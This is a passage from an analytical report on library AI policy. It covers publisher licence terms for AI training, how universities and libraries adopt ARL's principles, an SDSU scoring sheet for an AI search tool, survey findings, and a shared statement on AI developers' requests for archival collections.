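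The University of California has won such terms. In February 2026 its faculty committee on libraries, UCOLASC (2026), welcomed agreements with Elsevier and Springer Nature that it considered acceptable on text mining and AI, and offered them as a template. Other publishers, including scholarly societies, were still trying to forbid the use of content to train AI tools in nonprofit research, or to charge extra for it. The university's faculty senate and president had publicly backed the libraries' position since 2024. A smaller university with less money to withhold might not get the same terms.

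Universities can also be both users and suppliers of scholarly works for AI training. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes researchers at MIT who want scholarly works for training and in-house publishers who hope to profit from outside demand for MIT's own works. Principle 7 supports the researchers' position and doesn't mention the publishers.

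### Digital locks and secret terms

A researcher may face a digital lock as well as a contract. The US exemption for text and data mining lets academic researchers break the locks on books and films. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the latest version also lets a university give researchers at other nonprofit universities secure access to a collection it has built, even if those universities don't own copies of the works.

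In October 2026 ARL reported that the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, intends to recommend renewing the exemption, as the LCA and Authors Alliance had asked. The Register also acknowledged that licences impose limits. The exemption removes the penalty for breaking the lock, which would help the historian if her articles were locked, but it leaves the terms of the licence in force.

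In its most recent step, in October 2026, ARL stressed that its commitment to transparency about library contracts also applies to terms on AI use. *Transparency Should Be a Core Operating Principle of Research Libraries*, the original version of its licensing statement, tells members not to sign nondisclosure agreements with publishers, which can keep libraries from learning about each other's contracts. The statement put research libraries' yearly spending on content at $1.7 billion, at least three quarters of it on licensed digital material.

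Openness about licence terms could help with principle 7. The University of California has posted redacted licences that include its AI clause, so other libraries can read it and ask Elsevier for the same wording. Elsevier could refuse, but the libraries would know if they got something worse.

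## Have libraries used the principles, and does their practice match?

No one appears to have published a count of the libraries that have adopted the principles. Guides and newsletters often repeat the text, and at least one university library has endorsed it, but examples of libraries using it to make decisions are much harder to find.

### Repeating and endorsing the text

Published responses mostly described the principles and did not argue with them. Price and dh+lib repeated ARL's own account of them. UWM's *Ethical AI and Librarianship* (2025) catalogued them as a two-page open document with the geography "US", although they also cover Canada. Central Michigan University's *AI in Academic Libraries and Archives*, a LibGuide (a web page of advice on one subject), reproduces the principles. This shows that a librarian thought them worth reading, but not that the library follows them.

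In Canada, Kung (2025) recommended the principles to library administrators in *CARL AI Digest #1*, along with texts from Belgium and from IFLA, the international library federation. She suggested that libraries could adapt or draw on such frameworks. Her summary of the principles mentions access, bias and transparency but not copyright or licences, even though principle 6 cites CARL's submission. One of her Canadian examples, a case study of the University of Toronto's libraries, argues for binding standards, which ARL's principles do not provide.

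In New York, Stony Brook University Libraries (2025) went further, approving guidelines on 3 December 2025 that "embrace" ARL's principles. The guidelines repeat the slogan "no human, no AI" and settle some of what ARL left open. Stony Brook does not use AI to track or evaluate individual patrons. It also does not use AI to decide who is eligible for library services, so eligibility there is one of the critical decisions that principle 4 reserves for people.

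The guidelines match the principles less closely on vendors. Staff test the AI features that vendors add to databases, preview them where they can, and have switched some off because they worked badly. But the libraries also say they trust their vendors not to put the community at risk, which is in tension with principle 3's commitment to press vendors for openness. None of Stony Brook's eight commitments mentions bias, copyright or licence terms, so its own rules cover only some of the seven principles it has endorsed.

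### What a library has to add to reach a decision

San Diego State University's library had no agreed way to decide whether to use the AI tools its content suppliers were offering, which it could sometimes switch on or off. A task force of five librarians wrote a scoring sheet with six criteria, each worth from 1 point ("not good") to 3 ("good") (SDSU Library, 2025). They tried it on Primo Research Assistant, an AI add-on to the library's search system.

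| Criterion | What earns 3 points | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Meets a specific need and supports staff without replacing them | 2 | No way to adjust results step by step |
| Explainability | In-house or easy to understand, with training and an identifiable model | 2 | No explanation of how it searches |
| Ethics | Clear opt-out and a published privacy policy | 2 | Has a privacy policy, but hosting and data sharing are unclear |
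| Accessibility | Demonstrably accessible and inclusive | 1 | "Vendor siloed" |
| Critical literacies | Encourages critical engagement, for example by citing sources | 1 | Presents five articles as reputable without explaining why |
| Sustainability | Low impact, cost-effective and in line with the university's plans | 1 | Relies on the vendor; environmental impact unclear |
| **Total** | | **9 of 18** | |

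On this score, the task force concluded, the library would not adopt the tool.

ARL's principles are one of 13 resources that the task force listed. The principles may have suggested some of the criteria, but the librarians could not have reached the decision from them alone. They had to describe what good and bad tools look like, find out facts about this one, and convert their judgements into a total score. They also added sustainability, which ARL's text does not cover, and left out its points on copyright and licence terms.

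The sheet still has no stated pass mark. The lowest possible total is 6, so 9 is only a quarter of the way from the worst result to the best, and refusal looks reasonable. A tool with 12 points would be harder to judge. Adding up the scores also lets strengths offset a serious fault. A product that hid its use of AI and had no privacy protections would score 1 for ethics but could still reach 16. A library that took principle 5 seriously would probably require every tool to protect privacy, whatever its total score.

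Some of the scores are also debatable. Dependence on the vendor counted against Primo under both accessibility and sustainability, but it has little to do with whether a blind student can use the tool. Another group of librarians could reach a different total with the same sheet, but the two groups could see exactly where they disagreed, which they couldn't do with ARL's principles alone.

### Do university policies match the principles?

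McCusker and Michalak (2025) ran the broadest test so far in *AI Policies in U.S. Universities*. They searched the public websites of 50 universities, one in each state, for policies, guides and events that matched each of the seven principles. They picked universities at random from state lists and replaced any that had not published both a position on AI and some AI resources. They did not record how many they replaced.

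| Principle | What counted as a match | Universities, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | At least one free AI resource, such as a guide or event | 50 |
| 2. Bias | A warning that AI can be biased | 49 |
| 3. Transparency | A statement in favour of openness about how AI works, or of choosing open tools | 50 |
| 4. Human involvement | Advice to check what AI produces | 50 |
| 5. Privacy | A discussion of privacy or security risks | 47 |
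| 6. Copyright | Advice on copyright, plagiarism or citation | 49 |
| 7. Scholarly use | A discussion of fair use and AI | 49 |

The universities did less well on more specific questions. Only 35 discussed how bias harms marginalised groups, and 31 discussed what AI means for people with disabilities. Of those 31, 18 covered both how AI can help and the barriers it can create. When a committee found that ChatGPT did not fully meet the University of Michigan's web accessibility guidelines, the university responded by building its own AI tools.

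All 50 universities let professors decide whether students could use AI in a course, and 45 offered them sample wording for a syllabus. McCusker and Michalak classed 42 as in the early stages of policy, with guidance but no firm university-wide rules. The other eight also had firm rules on privacy and security, such as which confidential information people must keep out of AI tools.

Libraries were active in teaching about AI but less visible in making policy. Forty-seven of the library websites had a LibGuide on AI. Forty-two universities had a task force or similar group on AI, but only 20 publicly listed a librarian or other library staff member on it. Some groups may have included library staff without listing them, but the result fits Ithaka S+R's survey of library leaders, in which only 31% agreed that they take part in their institution's key decisions.

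The near-perfect scores on the seven principles are poor evidence that universities follow them. A high score on principle 1 was almost certain, because the study included only universities with AI resources and a single guide or event was enough to pass. Because of the exclusions, the study cannot show how common such resources are across the country. It also does not cover Canada.

Several of the tests also measured something different from ARL's commitments. The University of Oklahoma counted as an example for principle 3 because it recommended Microsoft Copilot, whose answers come with citations, but a citation does not reveal what data the developer used. A university could pass the test for principle 6 by telling students not to plagiarise, although the principle is about whether copyright law is adequate for AI. A library could pass the test for principle 7 by explaining fair use in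 a guide, even if it had signed a licence that forbade researchers from using AI.

McCusker and Michalak found no policy that explicitly drew on ARL's text. The overlap between the policies and the principles, such as warnings about bias and confidential data, does not show that the principles had any influence, because a university lawyer unfamiliar with ARL would probably give staff the same warnings.

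The paper gives two different figures for how many universities fell short on at least one principle, four in one place and three in another. Its results for each principle allow either figure. Three universities failed on privacy, and there was one failure each on bias, copyright and fair use, so the number must be between three and six.

The study also does not support the idea that having library staff on a task force improves a university's policies. McCusker and Michalak report that no library staff were listed on a task force at 56% of the universities that did not mention racial bias and 60% of those that did not discuss accessibility. But 60% of all the universities in the study (30 of 50) had none listed, so the gaps were about as common with library staff as without them. McCusker and Michalak accept that they did not find enough evidence of a relationship. They argue for including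 librarians because of librarians' expertise, which is reasonable, but the study did not test that argument.

### Adoption and staff readiness in ARL libraries

ARL's polls give a better picture of what its members are doing, although they measure use of AI rather than use of the principles. In January 2025, 40 library deans and directors answered the third poll. Price (2025), in *New Findings*, reported that 28% were implementing AI, 53% were exploring it and 19% planned to consider it soon. The share implementing AI had more than doubled since December 2023, but the number of libraries had risen only from seven to ten or eleven.

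Most of those leaders were also optimistic about generative AI. According to Digital Scholarship's *Tracking the AI Evolution in Research Libraries* (2025), 28% felt very positive and 63% somewhat positive, while 10% were neutral. Several credited successful trials in transcription and in creating metadata, the descriptive records that make items findable. Their worries included misinformation, transparency and environmental harm.

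By the January 2026 poll, a year later, early enthusiasm had given way to concern about gaps in governance and uneven staff readiness, according to ARL's *Tracking the AI Evolution in Research Libraries*. ARL's summary gives no percentages for this change, so some of the detail has to come from other surveys.

*What 698 library leaders are telling us about AI*, from the library cooperative OCLC, found that every ARL library in its survey had discussed AI in a structured way, while 54% of small public libraries had not. It also found that many libraries were still working out what AI governance should look like. Having discussed AI does not mean that a library has a policy on it, or that staff follow one.

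Ithaka S+R found that many libraries were not yet using AI in their internal operations. Their leaders cited limited staff capacity or expertise, ethical concerns and competing priorities. Many libraries may therefore have to start the teaching promised in principle 1 with their own staff.

### When AI developers want a library's archives

The 2024 principles mostly treat libraries as teachers, users and buyers of AI, but libraries can also supply the material that developers use to build it. AI companies have begun to ask research libraries for unpublished letters, manuscripts, photographs and oral histories, many of which exist in only one place. The principles do not address how a library should answer these requests.

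A group of libraries agreed on a temporary answer in April 2026. According to UVA Library's *Joining Forces*, the agreement followed an ARL session for members that drew people from more than 42 institutions. The University of Virginia Library coordinates the effort under its dean, Leo Lo, who also co-wrote ARL's polls. Virginia lists twelve founding signatories, including itself, Duke and Northwestern. WashU Libraries' *Statement of Shared Practice on AI Training Models and Archival Collections* counts eleven, probably because it leaves out Virginia as the coordinator.

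UVA Library's *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) has six commitments. Signatories agree to:

1. Classify each request as retrieval, fine-tuning, general training or evaluation.
2. Treat an offer to pay for digitisation separately from a request for AI training rights.
3. Find out whether the system can trace its outputs to the source material, and whether the library can later remove that material.
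4. Prefer retrieval, which leaves the material under the library's control.
5. Start from a presumption against broad commercial training where tracing and control are not realistic.
6. Record the kinds of request and terms they receive in a confidential shared ledger, without prices.

The difference between retrieval and training is central. In retrieval, the software searches the collection when someone asks a question, passes the relevant documents to a model, and can cite them. If a donor later withdraws a letter, the library can delete it from the collection. In general training, the developer uses the whole collection to adjust the model. Nobody can then reliably trace an answer to one letter or remove that letter from the model.

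Suppose a company offers to digitise 60,000 letters from a local civil rights group in return for the right to train a commercial model on them. A signatory would assess the digitisation and the training as separate deals. It would probably turn down the training or propose a retrieval service instead, and it could tell the other signatories what kind of request it had received. But it could also accept the whole offer, because the statement is voluntary, carries no penalties and leaves every decision to the individual library. The statement covers only new requests for special collections, and it expires on 3 April 2027 unless the signatories renew it.

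The statement softens an earlier document, *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026). Published in January, the protocol set the much stricter rule of "No access without control" and claimed a right to order a developer to destroy a model. Dave Hansen attacked the protocol in Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026), arguing that libraries should not make access depend on what a reader plans to do. He wrote that current methods can only estimate how much one document influenced a model's output, so a rule that demands exact tracing amounts to a ban. He also warned that charging for AI access would give libraries a reason to keep material off the open web.

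Hansen's technical objection does less damage to the April statement, which only requires libraries to ask about tracing and still lets them say yes. His argument about access applies to both documents. He accepts that some archival records need restrictions, such as those that could endanger living people, but wants the limits to depend on the material, not the technology. UVA Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice* responds to the general concern about openness by arguing that donors could not have foreseen AI training, so libraries have a duty to check new uses against the terms of the gift.

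That reply is only partly convincing. A family that gave its papers in 1955 did not foresee the web either, and libraries have put many such papers online. A better argument for caution is that a library can't withdraw a scan from a trained model, as it can from its own website. This matters far more for an oral history whose speaker is still alive than for an eighteenth-century ledger. Padilla (2026) took a similar view in *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*. He found Hansen more persuasive but wanted exceptions for material such as Indigenous data and oral histories.

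The email discussion that Padilla started also produced a good example of a restriction that helps preserve access. Hansen had written that the Dutch national library gave material to a government-backed model but denied it to commercial developers. He corrected his essay after Steven Claeyssens, a curator at the library, replied that both could have its public domain material but neither could have its copyrighted newspapers. Publishers had let the library put those newspapers online for private use and research, and AI training could endanger that agreement.

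The statement is compatible with the Library Copyright Alliance's view that AI training is generally fair use, though there is some tension between them. Fair use can allow a developer to copy a letter, but it does not require a library to supply it. The signatories also expressly reserve the right to argue for fair use. Their position is more awkward for collections already online, because a developer that considers its copying lawful may take them without asking.

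ARL discussed these requests on its policy blog that same month. It credited the Virginia protocol with starting "an important conversation" and pointed libraries to two ARL documents: its 2010 principles on digitising special collections with outside companies, and a model donor agreement that it updated in 2012. Both are more useful for such requests than the 2024 AI principles, which ARL did not mention in the post.
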